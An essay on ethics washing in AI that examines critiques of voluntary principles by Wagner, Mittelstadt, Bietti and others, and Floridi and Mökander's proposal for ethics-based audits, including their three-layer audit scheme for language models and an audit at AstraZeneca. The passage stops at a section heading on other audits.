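# Ethics washing and whether audits against voluntary principles can constrain AI firms

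## What did Wagner and Mittelstadt say was wrong with voluntary AI ethics?

Ethics washing means making a show of ethical concern in place of real change or binding rules. Greenwashing is its environmental counterpart. The term caught on around 2018, when companies and governments were publishing many statements on how to develop artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 such documents, 88% of which had come out after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. Transparency came up in 73 and justice or fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all 84, and documents that used the same word often meant different things by it. The documents that proposed audits as a way to achieve transparency came mainly from data protection offices and non-profits, while companies mostly proposed technical fixes.

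An audit is a structured check of a firm, team or technical system against a standard, called its baseline. An audit is law-based if a law requires it or its baseline is a legal rule. It is ethics-based if its baseline is a set of principles that go beyond what the law requires. For example, testing a hiring tool against a discrimination statute is law-based, while testing it against the maker's published promise of "fairness" is ethics-based. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) distinguish ethics-based audits from codes of conduct in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, because a firm need only publish a code, whereas an audit has to demonstrate that the firm keeps to its baseline. The baseline can come from outside the firm, like the OECD's AI principles, or the firm can write its own.

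Ben Wagner's short 2018 chapter and Brent Mittelstadt's longer 2019 paper criticized voluntary AI ethics before Jakob Mökander and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the main advocates of ethics-based audits, proposed the method. Neither Wagner nor Mittelstadt was writing mainly about audits. But an ethics-based audit takes its baseline from the kind of voluntary principles they criticized, so flaws in those principles are liable to carry over to the audit.

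### Ethics as the new self-regulation

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, writes that nearly all policy makers agree something must be done about new technology, but hardly any can identify what. Governments that cannot or will not regulate therefore turn to "ethics" as the easy option. He calls ethics in this role "the new 'industry self-regulation'", in which firms write and enforce their own rules. He sees this as part of a wider shift away from the state. For example, Microsoft had proposed an international agency for attributing cyberattacks in which states would play a fairly minor role, and the RAND Corporation had proposed one that left states out completely.

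Wagner's corporate example comes from a conference panel, where a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, repeatedly told the audience how ethically the company behaved. She accepted no responsibility for a DeepMind scandal in which the health data of 1.6 million people had changed hands without a legal basis and, by Wagner's account, blamed the British government. This is thin evidence, since it rests on an unsympathetic listener's memory of one unnamed speaker. But it does illustrate how someone can describe a company as ethical even when its handling of data was unlawful. Wagner concludes that a framework for going beyond the law can also be an opportunity to ignore it.

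He spends more of the chapter on the European Commission. In 2018 the Commission announced that it would base draft AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and that they would build on a statement by its main ethics advisers, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. Why not simply call for the implementation of the Charter, Wagner asks? The Group's list covered human dignity, but left out freedom of assembly and cultural rights, and brought in sustainability, which he calls completely unrelated. (That is a little unfair, since Article 37 of the Charter mentions sustainable development.)

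Wagner calls a right that goes through this process a "potential" right. Nobody can claim it or go to court when a company violates it. The Commission had threatened stricter rules without saying when they would follow or what they would contain. Wagner concludes that people who cared about the guidelines would, perversely, have a reason to break them, since only frequent and well-publicised violations would move the Commission to legislate.

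Some of this criticism goes too far. Guidelines cannot repeal the Charter, so people kept whatever claims they already had under it. The Charter mostly binds EU institutions and member states, not private firms, so implementing it against AI companies would have required new legislation anyway. The EU eventually legislated, with the AI Act of 2024. There is still a concern about the years between the guidelines and the Act, when a company could point to its support for the guidelines and nobody could sue over them.

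Wagner coined neither of the terms in his title. He credits "ethics-washing" to the internet-law scholar Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018, and he takes "ethics shopping" from the European Group on Ethics. Ethics shopping means picking, from many available sets of principles, those that justify what one already does. With 84 sets on the shelf there was plenty to choose from. (Floridi later put shopping on a longer list of malpractices.)

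None of this makes Wagner an opponent of ethics. He thinks that law and ethics can both improve conduct, and that designers who start from privacy, from values or from human rights end up with much the same practical advice. His difficulty is telling a serious framework from a decorative one. For that he separates "thin" approaches from "thick" ones, and a thick approach has to do at least six things:

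1. Engage all relevant stakeholders from outside, early and regularly.
2. Provide a mechanism for external, independent oversight, which need not be public.
3. Make its decision procedures transparent, including the reasons for decisions.
4. Keep a stable, non-arbitrary list of standards, with a plausible justification for choosing these values over others.
5. Ensure that ethics does not substitute for fundamental rights or human rights.
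6. State clearly how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

Wagner judged that both DeepMind's efforts and the Commission's guidelines fell short on many of these criteria, while the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, came close to a thick approach. Much of the list would be familiar to an auditor, who provides outside oversight and needs a stable, justified set of standards as a baseline. But Wagner never says what the overseer may do when a firm fails, so a company could invite an independent reviewer in, publish the findings, change nothing, and still satisfy all six.

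### The comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, considers the most encouraging feature of the same documents, their agreement on principles. A review had found many of them converging on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Those principles have shaped medical training, health policy and clinical decisions. Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, doubts they will do as much for AI, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

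Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and the law gives doctors fiduciary duties, which are obligations to put someone else's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. Their companies owe fiduciary duties chiefly to shareholders, so deciding whose interests should prevail becomes competitive rather than cooperative. Mittelstadt argues that strict rules stop medical institutions from putting profit ahead of patients, even though hospitals have budgets to balance and private companies develop many new therapies. AI firms face only patchy equivalents of these rules, such as data protection law. Fear for its reputation may restrain a firm, but only while the public is paying attention. Employees may protest, as some did at Google, often with serious consequences for themselves.

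Medicine also has a long professional history in which scandals have led to rules. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. In the United States, the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses led to the National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report of 1978. AI development has had no comparable turning point. Its practitioners come from many disciplines, they may never see the people their systems harm, and often no single person understands a whole system. So there is no settled account of what a good AI developer does that could be used to call a bad one negligent. People who write AI principles deal with this by using abstract terms like "fairness" and "dignity", which philosophers call essentially contested concepts. People can sincerely and rationally interpret these terms in conflicting ways, so agreement on the words hides disagreement about what to build.

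For an auditor, the worst of Mittelstadt's four gaps is the lack of proven methods for turning principles into practice. Hospitals have ethics committees, accreditation and precedents. In AI, somebody has to turn a principle into a mid-level norm, and then into a requirement for a particular system in a particular setting. Each step involves a moral choice that needs its own justification, and agreement on the principle does not guarantee agreement on the requirement. Suppose a firm promises fair hiring, and 100 men and 100 women apply, of whom 60 men and 30 women are qualified. A tool that selects exactly the qualified applicants gives qualified men and qualified women the same chance, which satisfies one definition of fairness, equality of opportunity. But it accepts 60% of the men and 30% of the women, so it fails another definition, demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance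 rates. To equalise the rates, the firm would have to turn away qualified men or accept unqualified women. An auditor cannot tell from the firm's promise which definition to apply, and that choice largely determines the verdict. Mökander and colleagues recognise that definitions of fairness conflict, but they design their audits to work with any coherent and justifiable set of principles fixed beforehand, so whoever fixes the principles still faces Mittelstadt's problem.

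Mittelstadt notes that researchers have tried design methods that bring values into engineering, mostly in universities, and that these methods are better at raising moral questions than at building a chosen value into a product or measuring whether it is there. They also cost money, and companies may drop them when they conflict with commercial aims.

Software developers are also less professionally accountable than doctors. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice suit and lose the licence to practise. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE, two of the largest professional bodies in computing, can expel a member, but that person can keep working because most countries don't require a licence to write software.

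### Do codes of ethics change what people do?

Mittelstadt supports this with research on professional codes. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 short dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a brief version of the code. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ statistically significantly on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

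Mittelstadt takes this to show that the code has little effect on day-to-day decisions, but a questionnaire can't show that. The control group had also just been told that their employer valued ethics, so the experiment tests only whether a written code adds anything to that message. In some dilemmas the ethics code could hardly have made a difference, because almost everyone made the same choice without it. When asked whether to copy the company's source code onto a personal drive to work at home, 32 of 34 students without the ethics code chose to stay late at the office instead, as did 27 of 29 with it. McNamara and colleagues report that earlier studies in other fields had mixed results, with several finding fewer unethical choices where there was a code. A side result may be more useful than the main one. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers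 had programmed cars to cheat pollution tests, and none of them was willing to write test-evading software in the matching dilemma. Students who did not mention the scandal were more willing.

The other piece of evidence is a 2010 meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, which pooled studies of unethical decisions at work. According to Mittelstadt, it found that merely having a code has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, and that a code has an effect only when an organisation builds it into its culture and actively enforces it. This finding supports auditing as much as it weakens the case for principles. If codes fail for lack of enforcement, an audit might supply some of it, provided that a bad result has consequences for somebody.

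### What Mittelstadt recommends

Mittelstadt makes five recommendations. First, people who write AI principles should define lasting routes to impact, with binding and highly visible accountability structures within organisations and across sectors. As part of this, he asks for "independent ethical auditing", transparent ethical review, and documentation of models and datasets. Second, he wants support for bottom-up work, in which researchers get access to commercial development and use real cases to build specific guidance. Third, developers of high-risk AI may need licences, perhaps beginning with those who make facial recognition for the police. Fourth, ethics should address organisations and their business models as well as the failings of individual engineers. Fifth, ethics should be a process in which people expect moral disagreement, rather than a search for technical solutions. The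 Oxford Internet Institute's *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist* (2019), a press release on the paper, adds a call for companies to disclose more about how they develop and audit their systems.

Neither critic rejects auditing. Wagner wants external, independent oversight, and Mittelstadt wants independent ethical audits within a binding structure. The paper also lists questions to ask of any statement of principles, including "How will you know I am following it?" and "What happens if I fail to follow it?" A competent audit can establish whether a firm is complying, but somebody with power over the firm has to impose consequences if it isn't.

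The comparison with medicine is arguably unfair, because AI was barely getting organised in 2019, whereas medicine acquired its rules over centuries and after several atrocities. Mittelstadt leaves room for this objection, saying that the principled approach could count as a success if AI ethics led to a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users. He argues only that principles are insufficient by themselves, as his title, "Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI", indicates.

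### Ethics bashing

Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar then at Harvard, thought critics of ethics washing were starting to reject too much. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), she used "ethics bashing" to mean treating moral philosophy itself as a corporate cover-up, a rival to politics, or detached academic talk. Her fuller version in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a journal special issue, names some of the critics she meant. Paul Nemitz had asked which AI problems could safely be left to ethics and which needed enforceable, democratic law. Philip Alston, a human rights expert, had joked that he wanted to "strangle ethics". Bietti replies that legislators and judges make moral commitments whenever they write or interpret a law, so anyone who argues for law over ethics is already doing ethics.

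Bietti's criticism applies only partly to Wagner. He calls ethics distinct from law and human rights, the sort of dichotomy she dislikes, but he also complains that using ethics as a substitute for regulation damages ethics. Mittelstadt, who sees ethics as a process and disagreement as a healthy sign, is close to Bietti's position. Harcourt (2026) echoes her warning in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, arguing that finding fault with AI can hide how far people are responsible for the values built into it.

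Bietti is at least as critical of companies as the people she criticises are. She argues that in-house ethics does little good outside the firm because the firm sets its limits. Apple forbade its resident philosopher, Joshua Cohen, from making public appearances, and Microsoft's AI ethics board did not disclose the reasons for its decisions. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020 because of political pressure after the killing of George Floyd, not because of its internal ethics process. She adds that moral inquiry loses its worth when the inquirer may not question what the employer wants. For example, an ethicist might be allowed to ask whether a face recogniser works equally well on black and white faces, but not whether the police should have it at all.

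Bietti's last argument applies even to honest and useful work. Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that rules on contested posts, may well improve those rulings. But it also draws attention to individual posts and away from the algorithms that decide what users see, and it may persuade the public that the company has the problem under control. An ethics-based audit could have the same effect, because a sound report on a narrow question might earn a firm credit on a much wider one. Bietti concludes that morality requires effective law and robust external checks. Her remedy is very close to Mittelstadt's, despite their differences over the word "ethics".

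### Telling a serious ethics office from a symbolic one

In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) define ethics washing as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in sufficient alignment with that signal. They leave out intentions because outsiders cannot observe them. This makes the definition practical, but it measures a firm only against the values it professes, so a company that chooses undemanding principles and keeps to them does not count as ethics washing. An audit against a baseline that the firm chose has the same limitation. Biddle and colleagues do not settle how much alignment is sufficient, though they suggest that it should depend on the size of the gap and how much harm the gap could do.

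Their main example is Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Google announced the council on 26 March 2019 to help it apply its AI principles, and dissolved it nine days later amid criticism of its membership. The members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year and give advice that Google's research teams were free to ignore. To explain why such a body is merely symbolic, Biddle and colleagues borrow a 1971 theory of power inside organisations. Under this theory, a unit has power if it copes with uncertainty on behalf of other units, is hard to replace, and is central, meaning that closing it would quickly disrupt the organisation's main work, whereas closing Google's council disrupted very little.

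From this they derive questions for journalists, auditors or regulators to ask. Can the ethics office refuse to approve a project, and has it ever done so? What is its budget? Can the company fire its members, and are former employees free to criticise the company? They argue that a firm that advertises its ethics is obliged to answer, and that a refusal is some evidence of ethics washing, though not proof. They do not test these sensible-looking questions on a working company, and they say the framework is not a research protocol. They also concede that an office with real power can still serve for ethics washing if it has too few staff for the size of the firm, waives its own reviews when a deadline looms, or helps executives hide misconduct.

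Biddle and colleagues identify three possible sources of this power: customers and campaigners, governments, and insiders the firm needs to keep, such as major investors or staff with rare skills. They expect pressure from all three to be hard to sustain, partly because the public can seldom find out as much about a company as a regulator can.

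## How have Floridi and Mökander answered the critics?

### Soft and hard ethics

Wagner feared that ethics would replace law. In the same year, Floridi's *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018) distinguished between ethics that comes before the law and ethics that comes after it. "Hard ethics" is the moral reasoning that shapes or challenges the law. It can justify breaking a law, as Rosa Parks did when she refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. "Soft ethics" is what one ought to do beyond complying with acceptable existing law, such as paying employees more than the legal minimum. It never justifies breaking the law or getting round it, so Floridi also calls it "post-compliance" ethics.

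If firms kept to this distinction, much of Wagner's complaint would disappear. DeepMind had handled health data without a legal basis, so any talk of its going beyond the law was premature. But Floridi was describing how ethics ought to work, while Wagner was describing what companies and governments did with it. Floridi also came close to the position that Wagner attacked. Discussing a House of Lords report on AI, he suggested that, given the right existing legislation, it might be better to foster an ethical approach than to promote a set of new laws. (Google funded the research project behind the article, as Floridi discloses.)

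Floridi limited where soft ethics applies. He thought relying on it was a mistake where governments disregard human rights, and named China, North Korea and Russia. In a shorter article that year, he wrote that the EU was the only place where people could practise it at the time. He thought the United States needed hard ethics on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, because regulators had just scrapped the rule requiring it.

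### Floridi's five risks

Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, described five ways in which organisations misuse ethics, with a remedy for each.

| Malpractice | Meaning | Floridi's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics shopping | Picking, from many available sets of principles, those that justify what one already does | Clear, shared and publicly accepted standards |
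| Ethics bluewashing | Making unsupported or misleading claims, or taking superficial measures, to look more ethical than one is | Public evidence for ethical claims, education and, in the longer term, certification |
| Ethics lobbying | Using ethics to delay, weaken or avoid necessary legislation | Good laws, effective enforcement and public exposure of the lobbying |
| Ethics dumping | Doing research abroad that would be unacceptable at home, and importing the results | Ethical conditions on public research funding, and certification of products |
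| Ethics shirking | Doing less ethical work in places where one wrongly thinks it brings less return | Clear allocation of responsibility |

Ethics lobbying is the closest of the five to Wagner's complaint, though Floridi cites the legal scholar Yochai Benkler on it, not Wagner. He worried that lobbying, or even the suspicion of it, would discredit self-regulation, which he considered one of policy makers' most valuable tools. He suggested that an industry-wide code of conduct could help expose the lobbyists, but that would still leave the industry to police itself.

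Floridi and Wagner disagree most sharply about the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in April 2019. Floridi discloses that he was a member of the group. He thought the guidelines were the closest thing the EU had to an authoritative public standard for good AI, and that they could remedy ethics shopping because any firm could now subscribe to them instead of choosing or "cooking" its own ethics. Wagner had treated the plan for these guidelines as a symptom of the problem, since the EU already had its Charter of Fundamental Rights.

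Floridi is right that a common standard makes it easier to compare firms. But signing up was voluntary, and firms could still choose from the 70 or so other documents he counted. He claimed only that the guidelines would make shopping for principles more obvious, if not more difficult. The guidelines also gave nobody a right to sue. This was Wagner's main objection, and Floridi's essay does not address it.

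### How an ethics-based audit works

Floridi's remedies required evidence and certification, but he did not say who would check the evidence. In *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, Mökander and Floridi (2021) proposed that auditors do this. Mökander and colleagues worked out the details in a longer paper the same year.

The firm is accountable for how its system behaves, and its managers are responsible for meeting its goals, including its ethical ones. An independent auditor checks the firm against a set of principles, while regulators monitor compliance on behalf of the government and the people affected by the system's decisions. The auditor may be a government body, a contractor, an industry association or a special unit within the firm, provided it works outside the ordinary chain of command. Wagner had asked for outside oversight. The auditor verifies the firm's claims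 and ensures that the firm keeps enough documentation to answer questions from authorities or individuals. Managers then decide how to respond to the findings.

Mökander and colleagues want auditors to combine three methods. A functionality audit examines the reasons behind a system's decisions. For a hiring tool, the auditor might ask why the firm ranks applicants by how long they are likely to stay. A code audit reviews the source code. An impact audit investigates the effects of the outputs, such as who gets an interview. Each method can miss things that another might catch. For example, software that calculates how much each input contributed to a decision could reveal that a hiring tool used an applicant's sex, but it might miss a proxy for sex, such as a career break.

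They also give seven criteria for a good audit, which should be:

1. Holistic, treating the system as part of a wider organisation and society.
2. Traceable, with assigned responsibilities and a record of decisions.
3. Accountable, helping to link unethical behaviour to proportionate sanctions.
4. Strategic, aligning ethical values with the firm's policies and incentives.
5. Dialectic, meaning that auditor and firm work together constructively.
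6. Continuous, monitoring the system's effects over time.
7. Driving redesign, so that findings shape the next version of the system.

Mökander and colleagues call these aspirational and doubt that any audit will meet all seven at once. An auditor who has helped a client for months may also be lenient, making the firm harder to hold accountable. Mökander and colleagues recognise this danger and propose that both auditor and system owner should lose their licences if the system fails, which presupposes a law requiring licences.

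In a follow-up paper, Mökander and colleagues distinguish three reasons for auditing. Regulators may want to check legal compliance, firms may want to control risks to their reputation, and customers, investors or campaigners may want to know whom they are dealing with. They focus on the second, with the aim of bringing systems into line with ethics guidelines. This is awkward for a proposed remedy for ethics washing, because a firm can also protect its reputation by only appearing to behave better.

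### Three layers for language models

Large language models made auditing harder because one company trains a model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, and many others build products on it. An auditor who examines only a finished product learns little about how the developer chose the model's training data, and one who examines only the model cannot know what people will use it for. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023), which Floridi co-wrote, therefore proposes audits at three levels.

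A governance audit is a process audit of the developer, covering its management structures, its records of how the model was built, and who is responsible when something goes wrong. It needs the fullest access, including to staff, documents and risky projects that the company prefers not to discuss publicly. A model audit is a technical audit before release, covering at least performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness. For example, auditors could put the 817 questions of the TruthfulQA test to the model and calculate a percentage score, although a high score would not guarantee truthful answers in a specialised field. An application audit examines a product built on the model. The auditor checks whether the product's purpose is legal, ethical and consistent with the developer's intended uses, then studies its effects on people before and after launch.

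Auditors at each level are supposed to use findings from the other levels. If a model auditor finds that a model leaks personal data, the application auditor can check whether a product built on it guards against this. Records of how the product behaves then go back to the developer, and the governance auditor checks that the developer uses them.

The 2023 proposal is stricter than the 2021 one in two ways. It would require outsiders to take part at every level, because internal auditors may collude with the firm and managers may ignore advice that threatens the business. It would also make governance and model audits obligatory for every company that develops and distributes language models, while application audits could be more selective. This goes beyond voluntary auditing, since the audits would be law-based if a law imposed that obligation.

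Mökander and colleagues leave open who should do the auditing and how to ensure that anyone acts on the results. They consider private auditors paid by the developer, a government agency, an industry body, non-profits and an international organisation, and they warn that private auditors depend on good relations with their clients. Governance reports would go mainly to the company's own management and usually would not be public. In the meantime, they advise developers to set up and fund an independent industry body.

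### Can a firm choose a test that it will pass?

Mökander and colleagues claim that ethics-based audits can counteract ethics shopping because firms have to state their principles publicly, which exposes their practices to scrutiny. They add that audits reduce the risk of bluewashing by letting firms validate what they say about themselves.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
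| Qualified applicants | 250 | 150 |
| Selected applicants | 200 | 120 |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 80% | 80% |
| Share of all applicants selected | 40% | 24% |
| Share of rejected applicants who were qualified | 17% | 8% |

The tool satisfies equality of opportunity, because a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of being selected in either group. It fails demographic parity, because group B's selection rate is only 0.6 times group A's. But by the measure in the last row, group A may be the one treated unfairly, since a rejected applicant from A is about twice as likely to have been qualified as one from B.

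A firm that has seen these figures can publicly promise "equal opportunity for qualified applicants", hire an auditor and pass, without lying and without the auditor making a mistake. Its public commitment has not stopped it from shopping among definitions of one principle. If it then advertises the tool as "audited for fairness", the statement is true but misleading, and Floridi's definition of bluewashing covers misleading claims. The firm could also have used its managers' past ratings to decide who counts as qualified. If those managers were biased against group B, the figure of 150 is too low, and the equal 80% rates conceal the bias.

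Verification works much better against plain falsehoods. If the firm had advertised equal selection rates, any competent auditor with the data would have caught the false claim.

Mökander and colleagues reply that a firm's choice of definition matters less than whether it discloses and publicly justifies that choice. They also suggest that auditors could assess whether a firm has identified and communicated its trade-offs. Read strictly, this would require the firm to publish the 0.6 ratio and explain why it is acceptable, which would give applicants and journalists an explanation they could dispute. But in the same paper they warn that publishing an audit's full contents may be undesirable because of privacy and intellectual property. Nobody in the scheme has the power to reject a poor justification, either.

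Letting firms write their own baseline is also a retreat from Floridi's 2019 remedy, which was meant to make home-made ethics unnecessary.

The longer 2021 paper makes much the same point as Mittelstadt about contested words like "fairness". It cites two other works that he wrote or co-wrote, but not *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* or Wagner's chapter. The short commentary by Mökander and Floridi cites neither critic. Floridi knew Mittelstadt, at least, since they both worked at the Oxford Internet Institute and had published a paper together in 2018.

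The 2023 paper cites Mittelstadt's critique when it discusses contested terms. Mökander and colleagues reply that audits cannot make a model ethical in any universal sense, but can reveal hidden choices and lead to decisions that are easier to defend in public. This answers Mittelstadt directly on one point, but doesn't address his argument that developers, unlike doctors, have no duty to put the people they affect first.

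### What the auditors concede

The longer 2021 paper concedes that ethics-based auditing is infeasible unless strong regulation compels it or the firm cooperates. In the hiring example, an auditor who doesn't know which applicants belong to which group cannot calculate the 0.6 ratio. Auditors may also lack the staff and computing power they need, and a company can use its inside knowledge to argue for weaker standards.

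In their commentary, Mökander and Floridi list 16 constraints on ethics-based auditing. They admit that differences in power may prevent anyone from correcting the flaws auditors find. To address this, they propose that governments keep "supreme sanctioning power" and authorise independent agencies to carry out the audits. They also want to resist any shift of power from the courts to private actors. The longer paper suggests a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies may sell them.

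These concessions leave the proposal with a dilemma. An ethics-based audit depends on the firm's goodwill if nobody can punish the firm for failing it, but if an agency can, the principles have in effect become law and the audit no longer goes beyond what the law requires. A legislature could compromise by requiring firms to undergo audits and publish the results, while letting them choose their principles. The hiring firm could then still choose equality of opportunity, but it would have to publish how it did.

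In his 2023 doctoral thesis, Mökander concludes that ethics-based auditing has significant limitations but can help organisations identify and reduce some ethical risks. He warns that, without a shared understanding of what such an audit is, a claim to have passed one is hard to verify and may create a false sense of security. AstraZeneca, the drug company whose audit he studied for the thesis, funded his doctorate.

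### Floridi's verdict on self-regulation

By November 2021 Floridi had given up on self-regulation as a strategy for the digital industry. He had long supported it as a complement to legislation, though he did not trust companies with everything. When Facebook favoured voluntary codes for keeping children under 13 off its platform, he objected that giving parents more control should not shift legal responsibility onto them. He pointed out that if a child buys alcohol in an English shop, the shop gets into legal trouble.

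Floridi had also taken part in self-regulation himself. In 2014 he joined a council that advised Google on the "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to remove certain results about them, and he believes it had some success. In 2019 he joined Google's short-lived Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which he came to see as badly conceived and as one of the episodes that showed how ineffective self-regulation was. He concluded that companies had been unwilling or unable to change at the top, that their many AI codes had left a widespread impression of bluewashing, and that law should replace self-regulation as soon as possible.

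Floridi here concedes Wagner's central claim, that voluntary ethics was not achieving what regulation would, although he does not mention Wagner. His position also differs greatly from the 2018 suggestion that an ethical approach might be preferable to new laws. But he does not accept that the ethics effort was merely a way to avoid law. He credits the expert group behind the EU guidelines with providing the ethical framework for the AI Act, then still a draft. If he is right, the guidelines that Wagner criticised helped to produce the kind of binding law that Wagner wanted. However, Floridi was a member of the group, so he is not a neutral judge of its influence, and the EU might have legislated just as soon without it.

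Floridi continued to see a role for ethics-based audits. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, published the same month, he, Mökander and two co-authors argued that firms would still want voluntary audits to validate claims that go beyond the AI Act. He therefore seems to think that the law should set the minimum and that voluntary audits can add to it.

### Going beyond the law where there is little law

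An audit that starts from legal compliance depends on how much the law requires. A European firm must already satisfy data protection and discrimination law before an auditor checks any promises that go beyond the law. Where the law requires little, a firm can comply easily, choose undemanding principles and pass the audit. By Floridi's own reasoning, such places need hard ethics, which means arguing for better laws. Yet Mökander and colleagues recommend ethics-based audits for countries outside the EU that have adopted the OECD's AI principles. The 2023 paper's example language models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, all came from American companies or their subsidiaries.

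Auditors can still do some good where laws are inadequate. They can borrow a baseline from human rights declarations or another country's rules, and their records may help legislators write better laws later. Mökander and colleagues also suggest that a developer could make access to its model conditional on an audit of every product built with it. A customer that refused would lose access to the model, a serious penalty that requires no new law. But the penalty applies only to the developer's customers, and the developer could waive it for any customer it wanted to keep.

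## What have voluntary audits and promises changed inside firms?

### The audit at AstraZeneca

Few researchers have watched an ethics-based audit from inside a company. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, did so at AstraZeneca, a drug company with over 76,000 employees. For 12 months they joined online meetings and read working documents as the company prepared for an audit in late 2021 and then went through it. They also interviewed 18 people, some more than once.

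In November 2020, AstraZeneca published principles committing it to AI that is private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial". A compliance document then restated each principle in more concrete terms. Under fairness, for example, the company would try to use robust, inclusive datasets and to treat people equitably, though this still doesn't specify which definition of fairness a developer should use. The company also wrote an online guide for staff, the Responsible AI Playbook, and set up an internal advice service and a board to review high-risk uses of AI. Each business area could design its own procedures as long as they fitted the principles.

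An outside professional services firm carried out the audit, and AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the work. The auditor examined the company's overall governance and then looked more closely at selected projects. It relied on interviews and samples of documents in both parts, which makes this a process audit. It did not review any code, datasets or model outputs, which surprised some of the staff. One told the researchers, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

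The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair, and followed up on the answers instead of using yes/no checklists. Mökander and Floridi thought the most fruitful moments came when the auditors and the company's own experts discussed how to measure qualities like fairness. They describe the audit as "relatively light-touch". It took 14 weeks and around 2,000 person-hours, about a year's work for one full-time employee. About four full-time staff had also been coordinating AI governance during 2020 and 2021.

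### What changed, and what the auditors could not see

Much of the change that Mökander and Floridi describe at AstraZeneca came from preparing for the audit. Managers talked to their teams about the company's principles, and business areas built procedures to show that they were following them. Several interviewees worried that the audit was taking up too much attention, and one had to remind the team that the point was to do the right thing, not to get through the audit. Even so, parts of the company still hadn't heard of the compliance document during the audit, about a year after the principles were published.

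This is some evidence that an audit can supply the enforcement that, as Mittelstadt pointed out, a code needs. A deadline and an outsider's questions got managers to act on principles they might otherwise have ignored. But AstraZeneca was already spreading the principles, and there was no similar unaudited company to compare it with, so nobody can say how much the audit added.

It is also unclear whether any AI system became fairer or safer. Mökander and Floridi did not try to measure this, and they accept that an audit with no technical element cannot verify claims about a system's effects over time. They do not report the auditor's verdict or any project the company stopped or altered because of the audit. They also do not say whether the board for high-risk uses ever refused a project, which is one of the first things Biddle and colleagues would ask.

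The auditors had trouble finding out what AI AstraZeneca had. The internal audit department wanted a broad definition of AI so that no risk would be missed, while some managers and statisticians feared red tape for methods they had used safely for years. One manager insisted that his area had no AI projects, only large-scale analytics using standard statistics. AstraZeneca settled this by listing examples instead of defining AI. An automated test that assigned patients to arms of a clinical trial was in scope, but a statistical test during data analysis was not. The examples help developers tell whether the rules apply, but they do not produce an inventory of systems. Without one, the auditors depended on the business to pick the projects they would examine in depth. Someone could have hidden a bad project, though there is no sign that anyone did.

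Suppliers were another gap in the audit. When the auditors asked about the data behind one system, an employee reported trying and failing to get access from the outside partner that held it. If audits cover only what a company builds itself, the company has a reason to buy its riskiest systems from others. Mökander and Floridi compare this to ethics dumping and recommend putting ethical criteria into purchasing and partnership contracts.

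Departments also disagreed about what counted as a risk. Research staff, many of whom worked with patients or their data, thought of harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. AstraZeneca was supposed to give riskier systems more scrutiny, so two departments could have given the same system quite different levels of scrutiny.

Mökander and Floridi argue that companies have good business reasons to pay for audits, because fixing a software bug in testing can cost up to 15 times as much as fixing it at the design stage. This argument supports technical audits better than audits based on documents and interviews with managers, which will not find many bugs.

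### How independent was it?

AstraZeneca wrote the principles, hired the auditor and received the results. Mökander and Floridi call the auditor "a leading professional services firm" and cannot name it because they signed a non-disclosure agreement. A patient who hears that AstraZeneca has had an independent AI audit therefore cannot find out who did it or what they concluded. Mökander and Floridi also list a stronger brand among the benefits of adopting and publishing the principles.

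Calling the audit ethics washing would be unfair on this evidence. The company spent a lot of staff time on it and let two researchers watch, including at moments that made the company look disorganised. The arrangement also meets Wagner's demand for external oversight, since he did not require it to be public. On the seven criteria for a good audit, though, it was much stronger on constructive dialogue than on sanctions, and the study reports no sanctions.

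The researchers were also not fully independent, because AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate. Mökander and Floridi acknowledge that such funding can put pressure on researchers to produce the results a company wants. They explain that Oxford administered and paid out the money, so Mökander received none directly from AstraZeneca. They also set out their role as independent researchers, told everyone involved that the work would be "constructively critical", and checked what employees told them against other sources. The university's ethics committee approved the study.

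Mökander also had personal ties to AstraZeneca. He thanks four people in its R&D Data Office, which had developed the Playbook, in his thesis acknowledgements, and one of them co-wrote another part of the thesis. None of this suggests bad faith, but it makes the study better evidence for the obstacles it describes than for the benefits, since neither the researchers nor the company had much reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

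### Other audits, and the promises to the White House

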